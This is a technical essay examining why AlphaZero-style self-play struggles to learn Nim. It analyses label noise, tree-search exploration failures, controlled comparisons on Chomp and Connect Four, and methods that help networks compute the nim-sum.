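Systematic errors can make most of a position's labels wrong. Suppose the program plays perfectly when four or fewer counters are left, but moves at random when there are five. In [1,2,2], only one of the five legal moves wins, so the player to move loses 80% of the time, and 80% of the labels for this winning position are wrong. When the program played the whole game at random, 50% were wrong. Better endgame play has made the labels less accurate, and more games between the same players won't correct them. In the simulation,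 however, wrong labels were always a minority.

The label accurately records how this program does from [1,2,2]. It is wrong only about perfect play, but the error affects other positions. In [1,2,4], the winning move is to take one counter from the heap of 4. Taking two is a blunder because it leaves [1,2,2]. But a value network trained on the labels above rates [1,2,2] as bad for the opponent, which steers the search towards the blunder, and the policy network then learns to prefer taking two. The opponent is the same program, so it guesses in [1,2,2] and usually loses, which makes the blunder look like a good move in the game results.

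On such a small board the search easily breaks this cycle, because it only has to look one move ahead from [1,2,2] to find [2,2], which the program already evaluates correctly. The labels for [1,2,2] then improve, followed by those for [1,2,4]. Self-play is supposed to work this way, but only does so if the value network can identify losing positions just beyond those it has learned, or if the search reaches far enough not to need the network for this.

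Zhou and Riis argue that self-play on larger boards enters a "vicious cycle" in which the network can't generalise to new positions, its poor evaluations mislead the search, and the resulting games add more noise to the labels. This is a plausible explanation of the seven-heap run, but they didn't report how many of its training labels were wrong, which is easy to count using the nim-sum. If the share of wrong labels stayed high in positions with only a few more counters than those the program had mastered, the cycle would be a good explanation. If those labels were mostly right and the network still didn't learn from them, the main problem would be something else.

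## How tree search can miss a winning move after millions of simulations

A long enough search could break this cycle, because a simulation that reaches the end of a game returns the true result whatever the networks estimate. Zhou and Riis tested this on three positions, giving their trained programs up to 4,194,304 simulations, compared with 50 to 100 per move in training. In one position, the search found the winning move despite bad priors. In another, it spent almost no simulations on the winning move, and on the seven-heap board it made no visible progress.

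### Nine visits out of four million

The position [1,3,5,5,9] has a nim-sum of 11, and the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy network assigned a prior of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The value network correctly rated that move as bad, but the search neglected the winning one.

| Simulations | Winning move's share of visits | Visits | Bonus after one visit, if the prior is 0.1% |
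|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 9 | 5.75 |

Multiplying each share by the number of simulations gives the number of visits. The search tried the winning move once in its first 64 simulations and didn't try it again in the next 65,000.

This can happen because a move with a tiny prior gets a tiny exploration bonus in the selection formula. The network left 2.6% for the other 22 legal moves, or about 0.12% each if it divided this evenly, so 0.1% is a reasonable guess for the winning move. After one visit, its bonus at 65,536 simulations is

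$$0.001 \times \frac{\sqrt{65{,}536}}{1+1} \times 1.717 \approx 0.22,$$

where 1.717 is the value of the exploration constant $c$ at that point.

Suppose the first visit returned −0.9, because the value network wrongly rated the resulting position as good for the opponent, and the best-looking losing move averages 0.3. With its bonus of 0.22, the winning move scores −0.68, so the search keeps choosing the losing one. The bonus needs about 480,000 simulations to reach 1.2 and close the gap. If the second visit also returns −0.9, the bonus drops by a third, and the search returns to the losing move until the bonus reaches 1.2 again. With these numbers, the winning move gets exactly nine visits in 4,194,304 simulations. Other combinations of prior and gap fit equally well, such as a prior of 0.02% and a gap of 0.25.

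Nine visits are too few to show that the move wins. The move leaves [1,3,5,5,2], where the opponent has 16 possible replies, and the search would need to find an answer to each. The first visit only evaluates the position itself, so the other eight can try at most half of the replies.

At least one of the 22 losing moves must have kept a better average than the winning move. If the search had worked out that all 22 lose, each would average near −1, and even a move rated −0.9 would stand out. But the search can also miss winning moves on the opponent's turn. For example, only one of the opponent's 15 replies to the network's favourite move wins. If that reply also has a tiny prior, the search may neglect it and overrate the move that allows it.

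The network had probably rarely trained on this position. Even a single visit in a 50-simulation search gives a move a training target of 2%, so repeated training on such targets should have raised the winning move's prior well above 0.1%.

### A position where the search recovered

The second position, [1,3,3,5,4,10], comes from the six-heap board. The first five heaps have a nim-sum of zero, so the only winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. The four moves that the policy network ranks highest all lose.

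| Simulations | Winning move's share of visits | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.68% | 3 |
| 256 | 1.17% | 3 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 3 |
| 65,536 | 53.7% | about 35,200 |
| 4,194,304 | 99.1% | about 4,157,000 |

This position was not obviously easier to search than [1,3,5,5,9]. Play from it can reach 10,560 different positions, compared with 2,880 from the other, and the winning move leaves 16 counters in both cases.

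The priors were less extreme, however. The favourite move had 47.4% and the top four had 77.6% between them, which left an average of about 1% for each of the other 22 moves. At 65,536 simulations, a move with three visits has a bonus of 1.10 if its prior is 1%, but only 0.11 if its prior is 0.1%. The larger bonus can overcome most bad evaluations. Once the search returned to the winning move, it could find that the opponent's replies failed and raise the move's average.

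Zhou and Riis attribute the recovery partly to the value network, which rated three of the four favourites at −0.97 or lower. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network also gave the favourite move on the five-heap board a low value. Its mistake here was to rate the fourth favourite, taking nine from the heap of ten, at 0.62. That mistake was also easier for the search to correct, because five of the opponent's 17 replies to the move win.

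### The seven-heap opening

At the start of the seven-heap game, the networks gave the search almost no guidance. The highest prior was 4.37%, compared with 2.04% if all 49 legal moves were weighted equally. The value estimates after the four moves with the highest priors were between −0.02 and 0.003.

Without guidance, four million simulations spread evenly would cover the 2,951,921 ways to play the first four moves and only begin on the fifth. No game on this board can end in fewer than seven moves, because each move takes counters from only one of the seven heaps. Such a search would therefore never reach the end of a game, and would have only averages of the value network's estimates to go on. The real search would have explored some lines more deeply than others, but it had no good way to choose which ones.

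There is also a mistake in the published list of winning moves. The nim-sum of [1,3,5,7,9,11,13] is 15, so the three winning moves are:

- three counters from the heap of 9, leaving 9 ⊕ 15 = 6
- seven from the heap of 11, leaving 11 ⊕ 15 = 4
- eleven from the heap of 13, leaving 13 ⊕ 15 = 2

Zhou and Riis list the second and third winning moves correctly, but they replace the first with taking seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves a nim-sum of 4 and loses. This may be a copying error, because they call the move "e7", which is also their name for the winning move in [1,3,5,5,9].

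| Simulations | 7 from the 11 (wins) | 11 from the 13 (wins) | 7 from the 9 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 1,024 | 1.66% | 1.07% | 1.26% |
| 65,536 | 0.89% | 1.61% | 2.79% |
| 4,194,304 | 1.15% | 0.65% | 0.38% |

The table leaves out their results for 256 simulations, where one share works out to less than half a visit.

The two winning moves that Zhou and Riis list received 1.8% of the visits between them, less than half of what an equal division would have given them, so the search clearly failed to identify either. Zhou and Riis give no figures for the third winning move, taking three from the heap of 9. The three moves they do list, one of which doesn't win, account for only 2.2% of the visits, so the missing move could in principle have received most of the rest. That would be surprising with such flat priors and values, but the published data show only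 that the search missed two of the three winning moves. Anyone can check the third with the trained models and position-analysis tool that they have released.

The mistake probably doesn't affect the policy network's accuracy curves. It would affect them only if the program that graded the moves had the same error.

### Exploration constant and noise

Zhou and Riis's exploration formula starts from a constant of 0.25. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, gives 1.25. The difference hardly matters at four million simulations, where the larger constant would increase the exploration bonus by only 18%. But in searches of 50 to 100 simulations, as in training, it would make the bonus about five times as large.

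The difference in scale widens the gap further. The MuZero formula assumes values between 0 and 1, but the Nim program's values run from −1 to 1, so the same bonus counts for half as much. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a setting of 2.5, ten times the Nim program's, to allow for a larger value range.

With an exploration constant of 0.25, small errors in the value network can steer a training search. In a 100-simulation search from the seven-heap opening, a move with an average prior and one visit gets an exploration bonus of 0.026. The four published value estimates differ by almost as much (0.023), and those differences are probably meaningless.

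A larger constant alone probably wouldn't have fixed the training. In a search this short, the MuZero formula is practically the same as a fixed constant, and the fixed constants Zhou and Riis tried, from 1 to 3, performed poorly. The 0.25 in the paper could also be a misprint, which could be checked against their code.

Zhou and Riis ran the long searches without the random noise that training adds to the priors, though the noise matters more in these searches. In [1,3,5,5,9] it would add an average of 1.1 percentage points to the prior of each of the 23 moves, raising a prior of 0.1% to about 1.2%. At 65,536 simulations, a move with that prior and one visit has a bonus of about 2.5, which is larger than the whole range of possible values, so the search would have to visit the move again.

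The nine-visit result therefore depends partly on the noise being off. But the noise is uneven, so a given search might give the winning move much less noise than average. It also affects only the first move and wouldn't help the search find the opponent's best replies. In a 50-simulation training search, the same noisy prior gives a bonus of only 0.01 after one visit, too small to offset a bad evaluation.

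### A guarantee with a very long wait

Tree search of this kind converges to the correct result if it runs forever. A move's exploration bonus keeps growing while the search neglects it, so the search eventually returns to every move, however bad its first evaluation. The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes, and the search has to overcome the same kind of neglect at every later turn.

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed that tree search can need an enormous number of simulations to find the best move. Orseau and Munos (2024) extended the result to AlphaZero's selection rule in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. Both papers use a chain of $D$ decisions. At each one, the program can stop and collect a reward or continue. With 20 decisions, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and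 so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing at every decision gives 1.

Early results make continuing look worse than stopping, so the search keeps stopping. Before it can reach the end for the first time, it must visit each decision at least $n^2/c$ times, where $n$ is the number of visits to the next decision and $c$ is a constant. Because of this repeated squaring, the number of simulations required grows doubly exponentially with the number of decisions. For 20 decisions with equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, this bound gives at least $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$, compared with about a million to try every path through 20 two-way choices.

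This chain is a worst case designed to mislead the search, and Nim isn't structured this way. The proof also doesn't cover programs that avoid repeating finished lines of play. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues more broadly that such results don't explain why tree search succeeds in games like Go with a practical number of simulations. MuZero, for example, kept improving at Go as its searches grew to about 100 times their training length. But the five-heap Nim program missed the winning move even with a search about 84,000 times as long as in training. Extra search helps when the priors and values point it in roughly the right direction, which they didn't do in [1,3,5,5,9].

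### Other ways to search

Gumbel AlphaZero would divide the simulations differently. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues designed it because AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network if the search doesn't visit every available move (*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, 2022). As *MiniZero* (2023) explains, the program draws a random sample of moves at the current position, favouring those with high priors. It gives each move the same number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats until one move is left.

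*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), a chemical engineering study, samples 16 moves and searches them in four rounds. With those settings and 65,536 simulations, each sampled move would get about 1,000 simulations in the first round, whereas the winning move in [1,3,5,5,9] got only one. The winning move would first have to be sampled, however. The chance of that is about 68% if the 22 less-favoured moves have equal priors, but only about 18% if the winning move's prior is 0.02%.

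Gumbel AlphaZero would be less useful in training. With 50 simulations split over four rounds, the first round has only 12 or 13, fewer than one per sampled move. The program would have to sample fewer moves and then judge them largely by the value network's estimates. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the method guarantees an improved policy only if the estimated move values are accurate.

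Backward induction, which works up from the empty board, solves the five-heap game by visiting each of its 3,840 positions once and checking 48,000 moves. A program therefore doesn't need a network to guide its search on boards this small. The search that missed the winning move used over a thousand times as many simulations as the game has positions.

Backward induction is much faster because it solves each position once and never revises the result. A standard search tree stores a position separately for every order of moves that leads to it, and it records averages that later simulations can change. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that in a large game, a search whose priors favour losing moves can be worse than brute force. The five-heap result shows that this can also happen in a small game.

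Proof-number search also looks for definite results, but it doesn't have to visit every position. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) applies it to Sprouts. The program marks each position as a win, a loss or unknown. For each unknown position, it keeps lower bounds on how many unexplored positions it would have to solve to prove a win and to prove a loss. It then works on the move whose resulting position looks easiest to prove lost for the opponent.

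In [1,3,5,5,9], the network's 97.4% prior would have no influence on this search. To prove that the opponent is losing, the program has to refute every reply, so it starts with the moves that leave the fewest. Taking all nine counters from the last heap leaves 14 replies, taking eight leaves 15, and taking seven, the winning move, leaves 16. The winning move would therefore start third out of 23. The order changes as the search progresses, but the program drops a losing move as soon as it finds a complete refutation, so it can't keep searching that move indefinitely.

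Čížek and colleagues also merge identical positions and use Grundy values to solve independent parts of a position separately. Their program solved 42 previously unsolved Sprouts positions, nearly doubling the number of known results. But a proof-based program can't determine the winner until it finishes a proof, which is out of reach for a full game of chess or Go. On Nim boards with dozens of heaps, it would need to use Grundy values, which for Nim amounts to using Bouton's solution.

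## Which part is to blame: controlled comparisons

During training, the network, the labels and the search all depend on one another, so a poor result doesn't show which one caused it. An experiment can separate their effects by changing one part and keeping the others the same. Zhou and Riis did this twice on the five-heap board, replacing the network in one experiment and the game in the other. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) changed the network's input and its labels on Chomp and Connect Four.

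### A lookup table in place of the network

Zhou and Riis replaced the policy and value networks with two lookup tables, which have a separate entry for every position. The policy table starts with equal probabilities for all legal moves, and the value table starts with zeros. When training produces a new target for a position, the entry moves a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \eta\,\pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid s)$$

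The value table works the same way. Everything else stayed the same, including the search settings and the 500 training iterations. Both tables reached about 80% accuracy over the positions on the board, and the policy table was right about twice as often as the policy network. Zhou and Riis conclude that the trouble on this board comes from neural networks' difficulty with parity, not from the AlphaZero training loop.

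The conclusion about the training loop is fairly well supported. The table learned from the same kind of search and self-play, so with five heaps this training must produce targets good enough to identify a winning move in most positions.

The experiment doesn't show that parity causes the gap between the table and the network. A table can't generalise, so updating one entry, even with a wrong label, doesn't change the others. It would probably beat a small network on many games with few enough positions to revisit often, whether or not they involve parity. To show that parity is the cause, Zhou and Riis would need to find a smaller gap on a parity-free game of about the same size.

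The value results also fit the parity explanation poorly. Zhou and Riis describe the value table's accuracy as close to the value network's, and suggest that values are easier to generalise than moves. But deciding whether a Nim position is winning requires calculating the nim-sum, just as choosing a move does. The accuracy scores are also a poor measure of how much either one learned, since always answering "winning" scores 90% on this board.

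The table's advantage depends on the board being small. On seven heaps, many positions probably never came up in training, and a table has no learned values for those positions. The experiment therefore points to the network as the cause of errors on the board where the original program did best, but it doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps.

### Nim with separate heaps for each player

In the other experiment, Zhou and Riis turned Nim into a partisan game. On the board [1,3,5,7,9], player 1 may take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and player 2 only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take loses. They kept the network, the search and the input format the same. Within ten training iterations, the policy network gave its highest probability to taking a single counter, which is always the best move in this game.

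This is good evidence that the code works and that the network can read the board. Zhou and Riis also take it as evidence that parity is the main bottleneck, but the new rules removed much more than parity. Neither player can touch the other's counters, so each is only trying to get more turns than the other. The best policy is always to take one counter, and the network only has to detect which heaps still have counters.

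Evaluating a position is also easy. It only requires comparing two totals, because the player about to move wins if they have more counters than the opponent. A player with more counters also tends to win random games, so the labels are informative from the first iteration, unlike those in ordinary Nim. Player 1 can also make mistakes in the partisan game and still win, because they start with 15 counters against 10 and can waste four of them.

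Zhou and Riis give the example of [1,3,5,5,2], where each player has eight counters. The network put 93% of its probability on single-counter moves when player 1 was to move, and 83% when player 2 was. With equal totals, the player about to move loses against perfect play whatever they do, so the example shows that the network learned to favor taking one counter but doesn't test whether it can find a winning move.

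A closer control would be a game in which the players can interfere with each other and the best move depends on the position. Chomp and Connect Four are both such games, though they differ from Nim in many other ways.

### Why square Chomp boards are easy

In Chomp, a player chooses a square on a rectangular board and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Chomp is impartial. Kong and colleagues computed the Grundy value of every position they needed, so their oracle could list all the winning moves.

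On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves only the top row and the left column, two arms of equal length that meet at the poisoned corner. A bite from one arm doesn't affect the other, so the rest of the game is Nim with two equal heaps, and the first player wins by copying every bite on the other arm. On the 9×9 board, each arm has eight squares. If the opponent takes one square, the Grundy value becomes 8 ⊕ 7 = 15, which matches the oracle's value.

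Standard AlphaZero played this strategy without a mistake on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards. Kong and colleagues treat these results as a check that their program works, and they publish one game for each board. In both games the losing side took a single square every time, so the program never had to copy a larger bite. It also had few positions to learn. The squares left in Chomp always form a staircase, so an $m \times n$ board has $\binom{m+n}{n}$ positions, including the empty one. The 9×9 board has 48,620, but only 81 of them can come up between the winning first move and the end of the game.

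General rectangles have no known formula, and their winning first moves follow no obvious pattern. The 9×10 board has two winning first moves. One removes a 3×3 block from the bottom right corner, and the other removes the last six squares of the bottom row. On the 10×11 board, the only winning first move removes 72 of the 110 squares and leaves two full rows and two full columns.

### Three versions of the same program

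Kong and colleagues trained a standard AlphaZero program on 9×10 and 10×11 Chomp boards and on Connect Four. For Chomp, they used a convolutional network with nine residual blocks, similar to AlphaZero's own, and 800 simulations per move. Each Chomp run had 7,000 training games, and each Connect Four run had 14,000.

They compared this program with two variants. One, which they tested only on Chomp, receives the three most recent positions instead of just the current one, following Riis's argument that showing more than one position makes Nim easier. The other gets extra labels from the oracle. Its training minimises

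$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} - \lambda \sum_a q(a \mid s) \log p(a \mid s),$$

where $p$ is the policy network's output and $q$ divides nearly all its probability equally among the oracle's best moves. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the oracle labels. The search never consults the oracle, and the value labels still come from game results.

For each program and game, Kong and colleagues compared 60 self-play games with the oracle. They also tested a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

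| Game | Program | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the oracle | Random positions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| | three positions | 0 of 60 | 48.3% | 6 of 34 |
| | oracle labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| | three positions | 0 of 60 | 46.3% | 10 of 35 |
| | oracle labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
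| Connect Four | standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| | oracle labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

For Chomp, the match rates count only positions where the player has a winning move. The standard program's first move was wrong in all 60 games on both boards, so it was neither an expert nor a champion. It usually found the winning moves once little of the board was left. Kong and colleagues describe its play as strong, but they report no matches against other opponents.

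Showing the network three positions didn't help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because a bite in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, while a move in Nim changes one heap, which makes the difference between two positions simple. They don't see the result as evidence against using several positions in Nim.

Each set of 60 games comes from only three training runs, and a program that matches the oracle on all 34 random positions could still be wrong on about one position in ten. The gains from oracle labels on Chomp are too large for the small samples to matter much, but the improvement on random Connect Four positions is less certain.

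### What the oracle labels changed

With oracle labels, the program played perfectly on the larger Chomp board and made mistakes on the smaller one. On random positions, the results were reversed. Kong and colleagues suggest that a program that always plays well from the start may be brittle in positions that good play never reaches.

The winning first moves support this explanation. The 10×11 board has 352,716 positions, but only 2,586 of them, or 0.7%, can still arise after the winning first move. On the 9×10 board, about 98% of the 92,378 positions can still arise after either winning first move. The 10×11 program could therefore become a champion by learning a small share of its positions, while the 9×10 program had to learn much more. In an ICML abstract, Kong and colleagues described the result as perfect play in Chomp, which is true only of complete games on the 10×11 board.

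The published counts also show how often game results gave positions the wrong label. Kong and colleagues counted the losing positions whose player went on to win. For the standard program on the 9×10 board, this was 15 out of 487, or 3%. They didn't count the winning positions whose player went on to lose, but their other counts give a range. The players alternate and the last one to move loses, so about half of the 1,287 positions are labeled "win", between 614 and 643 depending on how many games had an odd number of moves. Fifteen of those labels belong to losing positions, so at most 628 of the 800 winning positions had the right label and at least 172 had the wrong one. In all, between 15% and 17% of the labels were wrong.

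The same calculation for the program with oracle labels gives 15% to 16%, even though it chose far better moves. Its first mistake typically came about 12 moves into the game, so a single mistake could make about a dozen labels wrong. On the 9×10 board, the finished program's games therefore produced labels for the value network that were no more accurate than those from the standard program's games. The better moves probably came directly from the oracle labels. On the 10×11 board there were no mistakes, so all the labels were correct.

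These figures come from games played by the finished programs, and the training games were probably noisier. Kong and colleagues chose training moves at a temperature of 1.25 throughout each game. At that setting, if one move has 90% of the visits and another has 10%, the program plays the second about 15% of the time. Zhou and Riis's program played only its most visited move after the third turn. Choosing moves randomly until the end of the game makes the result a less reliable guide to who should have won, and this may have hurt the standard program more than the one with an oracle to correct it.

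### Connect Four without an oracle

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a seven-column, six-row grid, and the first to line up four wins. The game is partisan because each player has their own colour. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) notes that researchers have solved it from every position and published the tables. The standard AlphaZero program also failed to play Connect Four perfectly, so imperfect play isn't limited to impartial games.

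The 78.5% match rate understates how well the Connect Four program played. The oracle that Kong and colleagues used ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a move that still wins but takes longer counts as a mistake. In the one complete game they publish for the standard program, eight of the 39 moves are mistakes by this rule. Three don't change the result with perfect play, so the game has five real errors and a match rate of 87% instead of 79%.

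Other AlphaZero-style programs have come closer to perfect play. Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm*, also used the strict rule, on positions reached by a mixture of random and perfect moves, with the trivial ones removed. Their self-play programs scored between 84% and 92%. A network trained directly on 800,000 positions labelled with a perfect solver's moves scored 93.5% without search, so self-play came within several points of training on correct labels. Clausen and colleagues also found that when they evolved the search settings to win more games, the programs' moves matched the solver's less often.

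AlphaZero.jl's *Training a Connect Four Agent*, a tutorial for an open-source version of AlphaZero, uses the lenient rule, which counts a move as a mistake only if it worsens the result. After 75,000 training games, more than five times as many as in Kong and colleagues' runs, the program rarely made mistakes that looking 14 moves ahead would reveal. It was still imperfect in openings and long-term planning.

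A student project called *AlphaZero* reports scoring 50% against a perfect solver. If the two sides take turns starting, this is the highest score possible, because the first player can always win. Such a program would be a champion in the games it played, but not necessarily an expert.

### Labels from one move ahead

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested the value labels more directly. They compared AlphaZero with a method that ignores who won the game and labels a position using the network's own estimates of the positions one move ahead:

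$$y(s) = \max_a \left[-V(s_a)\right]$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign converts the opponent's prospects into the player's. If the move ends the game, the method uses the true result instead. Later blunders don't affect this label, because it doesn't depend on the moves the players make afterward.

On Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, both methods used the same amount of data and the same network design, apart from AlphaZero's policy output. The one-move method learned more accurate values on both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. The one-move method was stable in all 20 training runs.

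Boige and colleagues then put the more accurate value network into AlphaZero's search while keeping AlphaZero's own policy network. The combined program made fewer errors against the perfect solvers at every search length they tried. This shows that value estimates were limiting AlphaZero's play. It doesn't show that final-result labels alone made those estimates worse, because the two methods also trained on different positions. The one-move method chose a random move 30% of the time and used no tree search.

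Both games are partisan. In Nim, the new labels would still depend on the network's estimates one move ahead. If those estimates were all near zero, nearly all the labels would be too, except close to the end of the game.

### What is different about Nim

Parity can matter in partisan games too. Late in a Connect Four game, the safe squares may run out, forcing one player to drop a disc just below a square the opponent needs. Which player has to do this depends on whether the number of safe squares left was odd or even. But a Connect Four position usually offers other clues, such as how many lines each player could still complete, and a learner can use these to play quite well before it learns to track parity.

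Kong and colleagues say the program fails at Chomp because it doesn't preserve an invariant, which is to move from a nonzero Grundy value to zero. Such a move takes a winning position to one that is losing for the opponent, which a perfect player does in any game without draws, so this explanation doesn't identify a difficulty special to impartial games. The long nim-sums that make large Nim boards hard aren't obviously the problem in Chomp either, since most Chomp positions don't split into independent parts.

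The match rates are also hard to compare across games, because the odds of choosing a best move by chance differ. Connect Four has at most seven legal moves, and in some positions from the published games all seven are equally good. In 10×11 Chomp, only one of the 110 squares is a winning first move.

Erdős-Selfridge-Spencer games are a useful contrast to Nim because their exact solution is just as short. Raghu and colleagues used them in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2018). An attacker has pieces at various distances from a goal and divides them into two groups each turn. The defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves one step closer. The attacker wins if a piece reaches the goal.

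A piece $d$ steps from the goal has a weight of $1/2^d$. If the weights add up to less than 1, the defender wins by always destroying the heavier group. The surviving group weighs less than 1/2, and moving one step closer doubles its weight, so the total stays below 1. A piece at the goal would weigh 1, so no piece ever gets there. For example, three pieces two steps away and one piece three steps away weigh 7/8 in total. If the attacker splits them into groups weighing 1/2 and 3/8, the defender destroys the first, and the rest move one step closer and weigh 3/4.

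This solution is linear, meaning each piece adds a fixed amount to the total. Seeing only some of the pieces therefore helps predict who will win, which isn't true of parity. Raghu and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning methods, without tree search, could learn to defend well in easier versions of the game. Performance got worse as the distances grew and the starting weight approached 1. Even a linear network, which can represent the perfect defence, had trouble learning it in the harder versions. A short exact solution that suits neural networks makes a game easier to learn but doesn't guarantee perfect play.

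### The network and its labels together

Ordinary self-play targets were good enough for a lookup table on five-heap Nim, which suggests that the network is the problem, but a network trained on oracle labels played Chomp almost perfectly, which suggests that the targets are. Both results make sense if a network needs better targets than a table does. A table only has to average out the errors in each entry, while a network that hasn't found the rule also spreads errors to other positions.

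But correct labels aren't always enough. Riis's network had exact labels for 20-heap Nim and still learned very little. The Chomp network may have done better partly because it could memorise more of its game. Its residual blocks have about 2.7 million weights, or about 29 for each possible position on the 9×10 board.

The number of positions doesn't explain why Nim is hard for self-play programs. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, and self-play programs still learn to choose the best move most of the time. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120, yet a self-play program trained on it ended up close to chance. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the networks and the amounts of training differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the form of Nim's winning rule matters.

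None of these controls used seven-heap Nim. Training the original LSTM on exact labels for that board would show whether the network could have learned the game if self-play had given it the right answers.

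## Ways round the difficulty, and what each one adds

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a learner that can't find the nim-sum from single positions and final results. Each gives the learner something extra, such as the previous position, more steps of computation or partial answers. Riis works out three of them as ways round the theorem that shallow networks with bounded thresholds can't compute parity on inputs of every length. The proof assistant Lean has checked the constructions. Riis also trained networks on two of the three, always giving them correct answers to copy, but left to a separate study the question of whether self-play can discover these constructions.

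### Matching the opponent's last change

A player who has just left a nim-sum of zero doesn't need to recalculate the nim-sum of the whole board after the opponent moves. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 4. This changes the nim-sum by 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, and the player can cancel it with any move that also changes the nim-sum by 1. Applying ⊕ 1 to each heap turns 3, 4 and 6 into 2, 5 and 7. Only the first heap gets smaller, so the player cuts the 3 to 2. That leaves 2, 4 and 6, which again have a nim-sum of zero.

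A network given the board before and after the opponent's move can find a winning reply by looking for the one heap that changed, without computing a parity across many heaps. The extra information is the earlier board and a guarantee that its nim-sum was zero.

The method depends on that guarantee. If the opponent faced a nim-sum of $q$ and changed it by $\delta$, the player now faces $q \oplus \delta$. Matching the change restores the earlier nim-sum, because $q \oplus \delta \oplus \delta = q$. This puts the opponent back in a losing position if $q$ was zero, and in a winning position otherwise.

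For the same reason, the rule gives no opening move. Riis gives the example of a single heap of 2, which the first player wins by taking both counters. The first player has no earlier change to match and so needs a default move. If the default is to take one counter, the opponent takes the other and wins.

On a fixed starting board, one memorised move would fill this gap. A program that always opened the seven-heap game by taking seven counters from the heap of 11 could then match each change its opponent made and win every game it started. It would be a champion when moving first, without computing a full nim-sum, but not an expert, because matching doesn't help in a position that follows someone's mistake.

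### One position against two

Riis compared the network that learned very little from exact labels for 20-heap Nim with a second network of the same design, trained on the same examples but also shown the position before the last move. Each heap held up to 15 counters, written as four binary digits. To make each example, a teacher program that knew Bouton's solution moved from a random winning position to one with a nim-sum of zero, and a random legal move then made the nim-sum nonzero. The network had to choose a move that restored it to zero. Riis made a million examples this way and kept a tenth for testing.

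| Passes through the training data | Correct moves with two positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

The network with one position stayed at about 8% throughout. The second position also gave the other network about 12% more weights, but that is far too few to explain the gap.

Even with this help, the network learned in stages. After 23 passes, it got 46,206 of the 100,000 test positions wrong. In all but two of these mistakes, its move changed the nim-sum by the right amount except in the last digit. After 45 passes, 12,437 mistakes remained, all of this kind. Riis doesn't know why the last digit took longest, and the result comes from a single run.

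A self-play program would get much less help. In this experiment the heaps came in binary, every label was correct, and the earlier position always had a nim-sum of zero. A program that hasn't yet learned to leave zeros will rarely be in that situation. If its moves on a 20-heap board are more or less random, the earlier nim-sum is zero about one time in 16, and matching the change is a mistake the other 15 times. The program would first have to learn to leave zeros near the end of the game, where its search can find them, and then extend this to larger positions. Kong and colleagues gave a self-play program several positions without success, but their game was Chomp, where one bite can change many rows.

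### Simulated games as measurements

The second method gets the digits of the nim-sum from complete simulated games. Both simulated players follow the same simple policy, and the program uses only the identity of the player who takes the last counter.

In the simplest policy, each player takes one counter at a time. The game then lasts as many moves as there are counters, so the first player wins exactly when the total is odd, which is when the last digit of the nim-sum is 1. In the next policy, players take two counters from a heap for as long as some heap has at least two, and single counters after that. Another policy does the same with four. On heaps of 1, 4 and 7, the three games go like this:

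| Policy | Moves on the 1 | Moves on the 4 | Moves on the 7 | Total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | second player |
| Take two, then ones | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | first player |
| Take four, then ones | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | second player |

The first game shows that the last digit of the nim-sum is 0. Each of the other games gives another digit combined by ⊕ with the last digit, because the leftover single counters add moves. Since the last digit is 0 here, it doesn't change those results, so the 2s digit is 1 and the 4s digit is 0. The nim-sum is therefore 010, or 2, and the winning move reduces the heap of 7 to 7 ⊕ 2 = 5.

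This method adds computing time. Each simulated move needs only a simple comparison, and the count comes from the length of the game. With 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, four games take at most 1,200 simulated moves.

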